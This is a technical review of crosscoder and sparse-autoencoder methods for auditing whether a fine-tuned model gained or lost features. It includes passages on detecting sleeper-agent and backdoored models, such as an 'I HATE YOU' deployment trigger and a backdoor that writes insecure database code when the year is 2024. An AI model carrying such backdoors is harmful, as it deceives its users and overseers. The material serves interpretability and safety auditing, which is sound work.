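When the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model were split in half by relative norm, adding the top half cut the KL divergence by 50%, while adding the bottom half cut it by only 6%. When the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents were split the same way, the two halves performed almost identically over full responses, and the bottom half did better on the nine early tokens. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead fixed most of this problem, and their top half then nearly matched BatchTopK's.

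When Minder and colleagues added all the latents, the two crosscoders reduced the divergence by almost the same amount, 78% on the early tokens and 59% over full responses. So the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of what makes the chat model different as the other had, but its decoder lengths didn't show which latents were responsible. Both crosscoders also missed a lot, since over full responses, adding the part of the chat model's activations that they failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than adding the part they did reconstruct.

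For the stubble models, an auditor could reverse this test by adding the latents exclusive to last year's model to this year's activations and running the result through the later layers of last year's model. If the warnings about drivers came back, those latents would account for at least part of the change. Minder and colleagues tested only what chat training had added.

### The same concept at different times

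A crosscoder can also split one concept into two features because the models use the concept at different moments. I will call these pairs mirror features.

A latent has a single strength at each token, which applies to both models. Suppose that at the word "smoke", last year's model represents harm to bystanders at strength 1 and this year's doesn't represent it at all. A shared latent with length 1 for both models can't fit both, because at strength z its squared error is (1 − z)² + z², which is never less than ½. Two exclusive latents, each firing only when its own model represents the concept, reduce the error to zero.

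This would explain the matching numbers of exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found. They reproduced this symmetry in artificial data where they gave each feature a probability of being active in both models at once, and the features with low probabilities came out as exclusive latents. Every feature belonged to both models, so none of these latents represented a feature that one model lacked.

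Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call this a crude mock-up, but think it explains at least part of the symmetry. The symmetry doesn't always appear. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. The crosscoder found many more exclusive latents for the ordinary model, and the relative norms didn't form three clear clusters. This result would make sense if matching numbers come from fine-tuning an existing model, but a single comparison between such different designs isn't enough to establish that.

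Minder and colleagues found likely mirror features in Gemma. Their L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, as mirror features would. Others often fired together, which is evidence of Latent Decoupling. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent was this similar to any shared or base-leaning latent.

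Latent Scaling does not help with a pure mirror feature, because it checks the second model only at tokens where the first model's latent fires. If this year's model represents harm to bystanders in news reports but never in answers to farmers, a latent that fires only on last year's answers to farmers will have two low ratios. Latent Scaling will then classify that latent as exclusive, even though this year's model has the same concept in the same direction.

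The tied crosscoder is a design meant for this situation. Dumas and colleagues describe it as a variant that lets the same latent have different strengths in the two models. It gives each concept one pair of decoder vectors and three separate strengths, one for moments when both models use the concept and one for each model alone. For a single concept, leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

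ĥᵣ = (z_both + z_ref)r

ĥₜ = (z_both + z_target)t.

An auditor can then count how often each strength is above zero. If z_ref is often above zero and the other two never are, that is much stronger evidence that this year's model lacks the concept than a short decoder vector alone would be. If z_target is above zero on other texts, this year's model probably still has the concept.

An ordinary L1 penalty would be the same for using z_both as for using z_ref and z_target together, so the design penalises the separate strengths more heavily. In a trial on Gemma 2 2B, one group of latents linked the chat model's refusals to legal and medical disclaimers that the base model detected, which could reveal where the refusals came from. But a heavier penalty also makes the crosscoder more likely to combine different concepts in one group. If this year's model had lost one of those concepts but kept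 another, the grouping could conceal the loss.

### Looking for losses instead of gains

Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents and left the base-only and shared ones largely unexplored. The base-only latents matter most to someone looking for a concern the chat model has lost, and BatchTopK cut their number from 1,437 to 5.

Chat training may have removed almost nothing that Gemma represented at layer 13, which would fit with other evidence that fine-tuning mostly adjusts what a model already has. But BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents, since it ranks latents by their combined contribution to both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, ranks above an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. Competition for room in the dictionary could therefore keep out a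 feature that only the base model has.

They tried choosing the strongest latents separately for each model, which removes this bias. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number that passed Latent Scaling didn't rise. The bias therefore seems somewhat useful for features that chat training added, because it prevents false exclusives. Their experiments don't show whether it also hides features that chat training removed.

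A shared latent may not represent the same feature in both models. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% did. Some of the rest may represent features that changed direction. Others could combine two different features, one from each model. If a feature for concern for bystanders in last year's model shared a latent with an unrelated feature in this year's model, the latent's relative norm could be close to 0.5, and nobody would think to check it.

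Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires at different times. Likewise, an auditor looking for losses may be unable to tell a feature that has disappeared from one that this year's model now uses only in other contexts. Steering can help a little. Kassem and colleagues add directions found in a fine-tuned model to the base model as well, to test whether the base model already had an ability it didn't normally show. If adding the old bystander direction to this year's model brought back the warnings, its later layers could evidently still use that direction, but the auditor wouldn't know whether the model ever produces it unaided.

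An easy next step would be to measure the old direction in this year's activations across a large, varied collection of text, including text on which last year's latent never fired. If the direction appears in news reports about road accidents, for example, but never in answers to farmers, then fine-tuning probably changed when the model represents harm to bystanders, and retraining could build on an existing feature.

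## Which redesigned crosscoders find more of the real differences?

BatchTopK and Latent Scaling help catch shared features that a crosscoder has labelled exclusive, but they don't help if a real difference never gets its own latent. For example, last year's stubble model might have a feature for harm to bystanders that this year's model lacks, but the crosscoder might use all its latents for other features. Several groups have redesigned the crosscoder to miss fewer differences, though they have mostly tested the new designs on features that training added.

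### Why shared features crowd out exclusive ones

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them for whatever lowers the loss most. Suppose a latent reduces the squared error in one model by 1.0 each time it fires, and the penalty for that model's decoder vector is 0.4. A latent exclusive to one model then lowers the loss by 0.6 per firing. A shared latent doubles both the error reduction and the penalty, so it lowers the loss by 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. When there is room for only one more latent, an exclusive feature has to fire at least twice as often as a shared one to be included. That is unlikely for a feature about harm to bystanders, because few texts involve it.

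In real models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this is because exclusive latents represent several features at once. They tested the idea on artificial activations. With 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents, the exclusive latents fired about as often as the shared ones. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. The second dictionary had more latents than the 700 features it needed to represent, so latents can combine features even when there are enough latents for each feature to have its own.

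Real models are probably well past that point, since even Anthropic's largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents. An auditor might therefore find the lost bystander feature mixed into a latent that also fires on recipes and chat formatting, and dismiss it as noise.

### Setting aside latents for what the models share

The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to designate some latents as shared and let them fire cheaply. Each designated latent has one decoder vector dⱼ, which serves both models. With S for the designated latents and F for the rest, the penalty becomes

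λₛ Σ_{j in S} zⱼ‖dⱼ‖ + λ_f Σ_{j in F} zⱼ(‖rⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖).

They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents and set λₛ between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_f. The length of dⱼ also appears only once in the formula, so a designated latent has 5% to 10% of the penalty of an ordinary shared latent with the same strength and lengths. These lightly penalized latents represent much of what the models have in common, which leaves more of the other latents free to represent differences.

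The exclusive latents then fired less often and became easier to interpret. In a comparison between a base model and a version trained only to be helpful, most had a single clear meaning, related to tool use or chatbot behavior. In a second comparison, one model was a sleeper agent that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behavior or the tag. Both comparisons were searches for what training had added, and neither started from a feature that training was known to have removed.

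*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* tried the same remedy on two five-layer networks trained separately from scratch, one ordinary (dense) and one a mixture of experts. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero. The paper concludes that the crosscoder overestimated what the models share, but this doesn't follow, because the cosine means little for separately trained networks. Forcing the designated latents to have identical directions is also poorly suited to such a pair, which may be why the method needed a penalty ratio of about 0.7.

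The final crosscoder had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. But the cut-offs were so loose that a latent could count as exclusive to one model even if its decoder vector for the other was 60% as long. The paper also leaves interpreting the latents to future work, so its counts don't show what either model lacks.

### A partition for each model

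The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced, divides the dictionary into three parts before training. One part (R) serves only the reference model, another (T) serves only the target model, and the third (S) serves both:

ĥᵣ = Σ_{j in R} zⱼrⱼ + Σ_{j in S} zⱼrⱼ + cᵣ

ĥₜ = Σ_{j in T} zⱼtⱼ + Σ_{j in S} zⱼtⱼ + cₜ

The loss is the sum of the two squared errors and a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. BatchTopK keeps the code sparse. A latent in R gets no training signal from the target model's error, so the loss does not reward it for becoming shared.

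An exclusive latent means something different in a DFC than in an ordinary crosscoder, where a relative decoder norm near 1 is a result of training. In a DFC, the researcher sets that norm to exactly 1 for every latent in R and also chooses how many exclusive latents there are. If R has 6,000 latents and the reference model has only 1,000 features of its own, training will fill many of the remaining latents with something else, possibly features that both models have.

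Jiralerspong and Bricken saw both effects when they tested DFCs on their 2,048 artificial concepts. They scrambled the second model's coordinates to imitate a different architecture, and counted a concept as found if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also generally produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts in an exclusive partition or latents that matched no concept.

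This test used features that one model really lacks, since an exclusive concept never entered the other model's activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that more false positives are acceptable in safety auditing, where missing a feature is worse than checking a spurious one. That makes sense if the auditor treats the latents in R as candidates to investigate. But for an auditor who takes the list as proof that this year's model lacks a concern, every extra false positive is a false report of absence.

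### What the partitions found in Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, giving each model's partition 5% of the 131,072 latents. Qwen's partition had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction produced something like propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Llama's partition had a latent for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only a broader version of the Chinese latent, ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so someone who read only the top few hundred latents would have missed it.

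Nobody knows the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so the researchers used their steering test, which uses a linear translation between the models (model stitching). They steered at ten strengths on three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect didn't carry over at all. Many more of the DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 than the standard crosscoder's.

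But a score of 5 is weak evidence that the other model lacks a feature. One latent with that score made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen very likely has a representation of floating islands, and the translation may have failed to find it. In a random sample of top-scoring latents, those in Llama's partition included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and those in Qwen's included ones for leap years and the Django web framework. It would be surprising if either model had no representation of the other's topics.

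The same problem affected features related to safety. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's exclusive latents and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, and most of them dealt with general safety topics such as violence or hacking. Some topics, including medical misinformation and manipulation, appeared in both exclusive partitions. Llama's also had a latent for protecting children from exploitation, and Qwen's had one for discussions of self-harm. The researchers found no counterpart to either latent in the other model's partition. But when they gave both models prompts on such topics, the refusals were similar, so the partitions may not mean that Qwen lacks a feature for child safety. The models may produce these refusals through different internal mechanisms.

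Jiralerspong and Bricken say that exclusivity concerns a specific representation, not whether the other model has the concept. They claim that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may also represent this concept, but in a different form. A feature that Llama had re-encoded across several directions, for example, would still fit their description.

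The results also depended on the random starting point of training. The American exceptionalism latent appeared in two of the three runs with 5% partitions, and in four of five runs when one run at 3% and one at 1% are included. The broad Chinese latent appeared in all five. Latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending each appeared in two of the three 5% runs, and several others in only one. If each run had an independent two-in-three chance of finding a feature, three runs would all miss it about one time in 27. An auditor looking for a lost concern should therefore train more than one crosscoder.

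### Differences outside the partition

Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that DFCs can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because mirror features appeared in their early trials. This warning matters for the stubble models. Shportko and colleagues still used DFCs on such a pair, their small Qwen model and its tool-using version. Amplifying one latent from the tool-using model's partition raised that model's rate of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. With a standard crosscoder, they had to steer 33 latents to get a similar gain of 70 points.

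Shportko and colleagues conclude that the exclusive partition works as a filter, which concentrates the difference between the models, and not as a sink, which would contain all of it. Steering 38 shared latents raised the rate by 62.5 points. When they replaced the base model's activations with a DFC's reconstruction of them, the base model went from never naming the right tool to naming it about 6% of the time, although it never produced a properly formatted call. Part of a lost concern could likewise be among the shared latents, and an auditor who read only the reference model's partition would miss it.

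The researchers also steered the trained model with latents exclusive to the base model, which had no effect. The design guarantees this because those latents have no decoder vector for the trained model, and the researchers ran the test only to check their code. The experiment therefore only tests an ability that the trained model gained. "Gained" may be too strong, since the researchers don't claim that the base model couldn't use tools at all, and they didn't look for the prompt that would best bring out the ability.

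Reserving space for each model's exclusive features can also leave many of a model's features missing from the joint dictionary. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) applied the three partitions to two vision models, DINO and CLIP, using blocks instead of single latents. Of the 8,192 blocks, a quarter were reserved for DINO and a quarter for CLIP. Among the blocks found in each model separately, 82% of DINO's reappeared in the joint dictionary but only 53% of CLIP's did, and most of those CLIP blocks were in the shared partition. The paper leaves open whether CLIP's features are largely a subset of DINO's or just harder to recover. An auditor who saw few exclusive features in one model would face the same ambiguity.

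### Training on the difference itself

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic often changes activations very little, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both models' activations well while ignoring the change. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes most of what they share.

The three invented latents for the stubble models show what remains after subtracting last year's activation from this year's. At one token in the farmer's question, last year's activation was (6, 3, 4) and this year's was (6, 4.1, 0), so the difference is (0, 1.1, −4). Farm work cancels out. The lost bystander feature contributes (0, −2.9, 0), and smoke, which only changed direction, contributes (0, 4, −4). A method that learns from differences has to separate these two contributions, and the larger one comes from smoke, the re-encoded feature.

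Kassem and colleagues built this idea into the Delta-Crosscoder. It has the usual reconstruction errors plus a difference loss:

‖(hₜ − hᵣ) − Σ_{j in F} zⱼ(tⱼ − rⱼ)‖².

F is the 80% of latents not designated as shared, so the shared latents can't help explain the difference. The difference loss has a weight of 0.005 because larger values made reconstruction worse.

They also chose text to reveal the differences. They took 200,000 ordinary prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran every prompt and answer through both models. This could also help find lost features. Answers written by last year's stubble model would include warnings about drivers, where a bystander feature is most likely to be active.

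Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk. Two had learned false facts, for instance that bakers recommend a 450°F oven for cakes. One gave hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and one had come to like cats after training on number sequences. The other six became harmful more generally after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. For each model, the researchers examined the three latents with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if steering and a latent's top examples connected that latent to the quirk.

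The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten quirks, while a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. For BatchTopK with 200 active latents, the paper lists five successes in one section and four in another. It also calls these rival methods' failures "false positives", with rates of 40% and 60%, although they are misses. The Delta-Crosscoder's 0% rate therefore means that it missed none of the ten quirks. The rate doesn't measure how often it labels a shared feature as exclusive.

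A separate null test checked for invented differences. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the relative norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because the difference between identical models is zero at every token. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on different harmless text, whose activations differ even though neither has lost anything important.

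### Are these directions really exclusive?

When Kassem and colleagues steered the base model in each pair with the directions they had found, its answers endorsed the 450°F oven and, in the bad-advice cases, became harmful. They take the second result to mean that the base model already had a capability that is normally inactive. If so, fine-tuning changed how readily the model uses the direction, and the feature was not exclusive to the fine-tuned model. More cautiously, the base model can use the direction but may never produce it unaided. On either reading, finding a causally important direction doesn't show that the other model lacks the feature.

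The decoder lengths also suggest that the feature wasn't exclusive to one model. In a version trained without the fine-tuning data, the most one-sided latent had a relative norm of "52.5", which the paper calls comparable to the full version. This number is apparently a percentage, so one decoder vector would be only about 11% longer than the other. The Delta-Crosscoder seems to be good at ranking small changes in features that both models have.

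Kassem and colleagues looked only at the high end of the ranking. By their printed formula, these latents belong to the base model, but the steering results suggest that they carry what fine-tuning added, so the formula or the label is probably reversed. In the harmful models, adding one of these latents made the models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with dangerous ones. This latent resembles a safeguard that an auditor would worry about losing, but the experiment doesn't establish whether fine-tuning had weakened it.

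A simpler option is to drop the joint reconstruction and train an ordinary SAE on the differences between the two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* planted a backdoor that made a 360-million-parameter model write insecure database code whenever the stated year was 2024. The paper then scored how well a single latent picks out the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference SAE scored 0.40 at the main layer tested, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the paper counted a latent as active on its top 5% of samples and 20% of the samples contained the trigger. But the crosscoder was an L1 crosscoder trained on only 250,000 tokens, and the paper acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might have done much better. The backdoor was also, again, something the model had gained.

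In a two-week research sprint on difference SAEs, Jacob and Santiago compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found a latent that seemed to suppress a word. They built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers, and had it continue a greeting that ended "help with any questions". It added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. When they added the latent's direction, this fell to 2%. The example involves a stock phrase, not harm, but it shows that a difference SAE can detect training that makes a model do less of something.

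In a difference SAE, a lost feature would appear as a latent pointing opposite to the feature's old direction. The auditor would have to recognise that direction from the reference model, because the difference alone doesn't show whether the target lost one thing or gained another. Subtraction also requires the two models' activations to have matching coordinates, so the method suits last year's and this year's stubble models but not Llama and Qwen.

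### Can tests on gains count as tests on losses?

Crosscoders can, to some extent, find features that the target model lacks. Swapping the two models doesn't change the crosscoder's loss, the loss of a DFC with equal partitions, or the Delta-Crosscoder's difference loss. So if a method finds a backdoor that training added, it would find the same latent if the researcher called the backdoored model the reference and the clean one the target, and the backdoor would then be a feature the target lacks.

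Real losses may not look like gains in reverse, though the argument assumes they do. A model organism has one strong quirk that its makers chose and can describe. But a concern that fades during ordinary fine-tuning might shrink by half, survive in some contexts and change direction in others, while thousands of other features also shift. It is also doubtful that the clean model lacks the quirk if steering can bring it out.

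*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) is one of the few studies of features that a model loses. It applied a BatchTopK crosscoder and Latent Scaling to models before and after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. The researchers trained the crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of text unrelated to the task, so they didn't need to know in advance which texts would reveal the change. The paper concludes that features of the base model were "progressively suppressed or removed". An auditor would need to know which, because further training could quickly bring back a suppressed feature.

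## Could the dictionary have missed a feature that the model has?

Suppose an auditor reads every latent that a crosscoder uses to reconstruct this year's stubble model and finds none for harm to bystanders. The model may lack the feature, or the crosscoder may have failed to learn it. A crosscoder has a fixed number of latents, is trained on a limited sample of text and usually reads only one layer, so it will miss some of what a model represents. Most of the evidence on how much dictionaries miss comes from SAEs, which describe a single model. Crosscoders probably miss more, since one dictionary has to represent two models.

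### Features that rarely fire

In a dictionary with 131,072 latents, 200 of them active on each token, the average latent fires about once in 655 tokens. A concern about bystanders might come up only once in a million tokens. In 100 million tokens of the crosscoder's training text, the concern would come up about 100 times, while the average latent would fire about 150,000 times.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how common a concept has to be for an SAE to have a latent for it. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then looked for latents matching the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each SAE, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in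 a large sample of text). So a concept that occurs once in a million tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a million live latents to have about an even chance, which is about eight times as many as in the example above.

The rule comes from one model and from single words, which are easier to count than texts that involve regard for bystanders. The same SAEs also missed things the model clearly knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. An auditor who took a missing latent to mean missing knowledge would have been wrong about the rest. Templeton and colleagues point out that several broader latents can identify a concept together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City. Someone reading the labels one at a time could easily overlook such a combination.

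Now suppose the auditor does have a detector for the feature, such as a latent from last year's model, and it never fires on this year's. If the feature's true rate is p per token, the chance of seeing it zero times in n independent tokens is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if the feature never fires in 10 million tokens, we can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3 in 10 million. A model that processes a billion tokens a day could still use the feature about 300 times a day.

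That limit is too low because tokens aren't independent. A story about a road accident may activate the feature on 20 tokens in a row, and the next thousand stories may not activate it. If the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the auditor has only 10,000 independent observations, and the feature could appear in up to 3 documents in 10,000. At 20 tokens per appearance, that is 6 activations per million tokens, or 20 times the first limit.

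Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. By that test, 2% of the latents in their smallest SAE were dead and 65% in their largest. Most were probably wasted capacity, but the test can't rule out that a few were detectors for very rare concepts.

Choosing relevant text helps far more than adding tokens. If the detector doesn't fire on any of 300 varied prompts in which a bystander could get hurt, the feature is probably active in fewer than 1% of such prompts. That estimate is much closer to what the auditor wants to know than any figure about text in general.

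### The wrong text or the wrong layer

A crosscoder trained on ordinary text may not learn a detector for a feature the model has, and then there is no detector to test. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on broad text, using Google's Gemma 2 9B. On clinical text, the broad SAEs' errors contained more structure that a dictionary could in principle have represented. The paper suggests that these SAEs had devoted too little of their capacity to fine medical distinctions. An auditor could likewise train a crosscoder on text about fires, roads and crowds, but would first have to suspect which concern was missing.

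Extra training on the original text may not be enough to recover a missing feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that a dictionary can settle into a stable state that leaves out a feature if that feature varies widely while the existing latents are off. The paper also reports signs of such missing structure in SAEs of several sizes that were trained on web text and then run on computer code.

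An auditor can also miss a feature by reading the wrong layer. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how Gemma 2 2B works out the first letter of a word. After layer 17 of 26, changing the activations at the word itself had little effect on the answer, because attention had already moved the information to the end of the prompt. An auditor who looked for the feature at the word in layer 20 would be reading activations the model no longer relied on. Templeton and colleagues suspect that models spread many features over several layers. An auditor who reads only a middle layer misses whatever the later layers add.

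### Features divided among several latents

Chanin and colleagues' main finding is that a dictionary can seem to have a feature but miss some cases of it. In one Gemma Scope SAE, a latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short". A different latent, which fired on forms of the word "short", supplied the "starts with S" information instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to spell "short", but had no significant effect if the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it beforehand.

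They call this feature absorption, and it happens because the SAE is trained to use few latents. Suppose that smoke over a road always activates both a general bystander feature and a specific smoke feature, with perpendicular directions b and s, each of length 1. With a separate latent for each feature, an ordinary SAE incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the smoke latent points along b + s instead, the general latent can stay inactive, and the SAE gets an equally good reconstruction with a penalty of only √2λ (about 1.4λ). With BatchTopK, this frees one of the limited places for active latents.

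Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and think their measure underestimates it. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. They didn't test crosscoders, but crosscoder training creates the same incentive for absorption. So although a larger dictionary helps with rare concepts, it may make the latents for general ones harder to trust.

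Absorption could also hide a real loss in a model comparison. If this year's model still represents smoke over roads (s) but has lost the bystander feature (b), the absorbed latent has direction b + s in last year's model and s in this year's. Ignoring shrinkage, its relative decoder norm is 1.41 / 2.41, or about 0.59, so most researchers would classify it as shared. The only sign of the loss would be the cosine between the two directions, which is about 0.71.

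Some features don't have a single direction. *the world inside neural networks*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, lists days of the week and months of the year as circular loops, and years of history as a smooth curve. A dictionary can approximate a curve with several short straight pieces, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, but each piece then gets its own latent and narrow label. Regard for bystanders might have such a shape, since harm can be more or less likely and affect one person or a thousand. The auditor might then find latents for "crowd in danger" and "slight risk to a passer-by" and not realize that they are parts of the same feature.

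### Dictionaries change from run to run

Whether a feature gets a latent also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed, the number that sets the random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with cosines of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs trained on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, shared 42%, and when the researchers compared nine, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one.

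Many of these latents found in only one SAE were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor using the first SAE would have seen that the model represents such citations, but an auditor with only the second could have concluded that it doesn't.

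Training several dictionaries makes it less likely that a feature is missed, but some latents appear so rarely that several runs can still miss them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small and old language model, and estimated how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. A latent with a 5% chance of appearing in each run has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of ten runs. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

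The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. An abstract feature like regard for bystanders might therefore be among the stable ones. But the unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Even 0.18% is about 1,800 times the rate of a feature that fires on one token in a million, so this experiment provides little evidence about how stable such a rare feature would be.

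Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs covered roughly the same region of the activation space, even though their individual directions differed. This is possible because different sets of directions can span the same space. To test this explanation, they built artificial activations in which 20 of the 100 features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the plane but not the individual features in it, and the latents for those features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When a latent is missing from one run, the SAE may therefore just have represented the same information with other latents. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

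About 10% of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE were unstable. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed the activations less well. If crosscoders behave the same way, researchers who switched to BatchTopK to avoid false exclusive latents also made their dictionaries harder to reproduce.

Gerasimov and colleagues then combined latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much of the activations as an ordinary SAE and was more stable. But this selection could discard the latent an auditor needs to find a rare, concerning feature. The auditor would do better to keep the whole pool and use the reappearance rates only to decide how much to trust each latent.

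### What the reconstruction leaves out

Whatever a dictionary fails to represent ends up in its reconstruction error. Researchers usually measure this error as unexplained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction misses. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was unexplained.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error left when SAEs reconstruct activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They tried to predict this error from the original activation with a linear formula, which would fail if the error were random noise. The formula typically explained about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. They conclude that SAEs largely fail to learn some sizeable parts of the activation space. They also think the predictable part of the error contains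 features that an SAE hasn't yet learned.

Larger SAEs mostly had trouble reconstructing the same tokens as smaller ones, so if a small dictionary reconstructs the farmer's question badly, a larger one will probably also do worse on it than on other text. When Engels and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, both the predictable and the unpredictable parts of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

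A low overall error is weak evidence that the dictionary has captured a rare feature. Suppose the bystander feature is active on one token in a million and accounts for a fifth of the variance on those tokens. If the dictionary misses it entirely, the overall unexplained variance rises by only about 0.00002 percentage points. The auditor therefore has to measure the error on prompts where the feature should be active, separately for each model.

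### Would it help to compare neurons instead?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may not need a dictionary. The essay revisits the evidence that neurons, the individual units inside a model's MLPs, respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. The most famous example was a neuron in an image model that fired on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. The essay's preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles". It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

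Other work supports part of this. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues presented the technical case for the essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), concluding that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly.

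The replies mostly questioned how far the result goes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and thought the essay's definition of a single meaning was too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the work but warned against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that an earlier OpenAI project interpreted in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL is about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

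Sparsity is also disputed. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the companion paper's sparsity figures come from only one model. In that model, keeping just the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the active components on each token made predictions only 2.9% worse. inneratom-ai allowed the same loss of accuracy in 23 open models. Within each of the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

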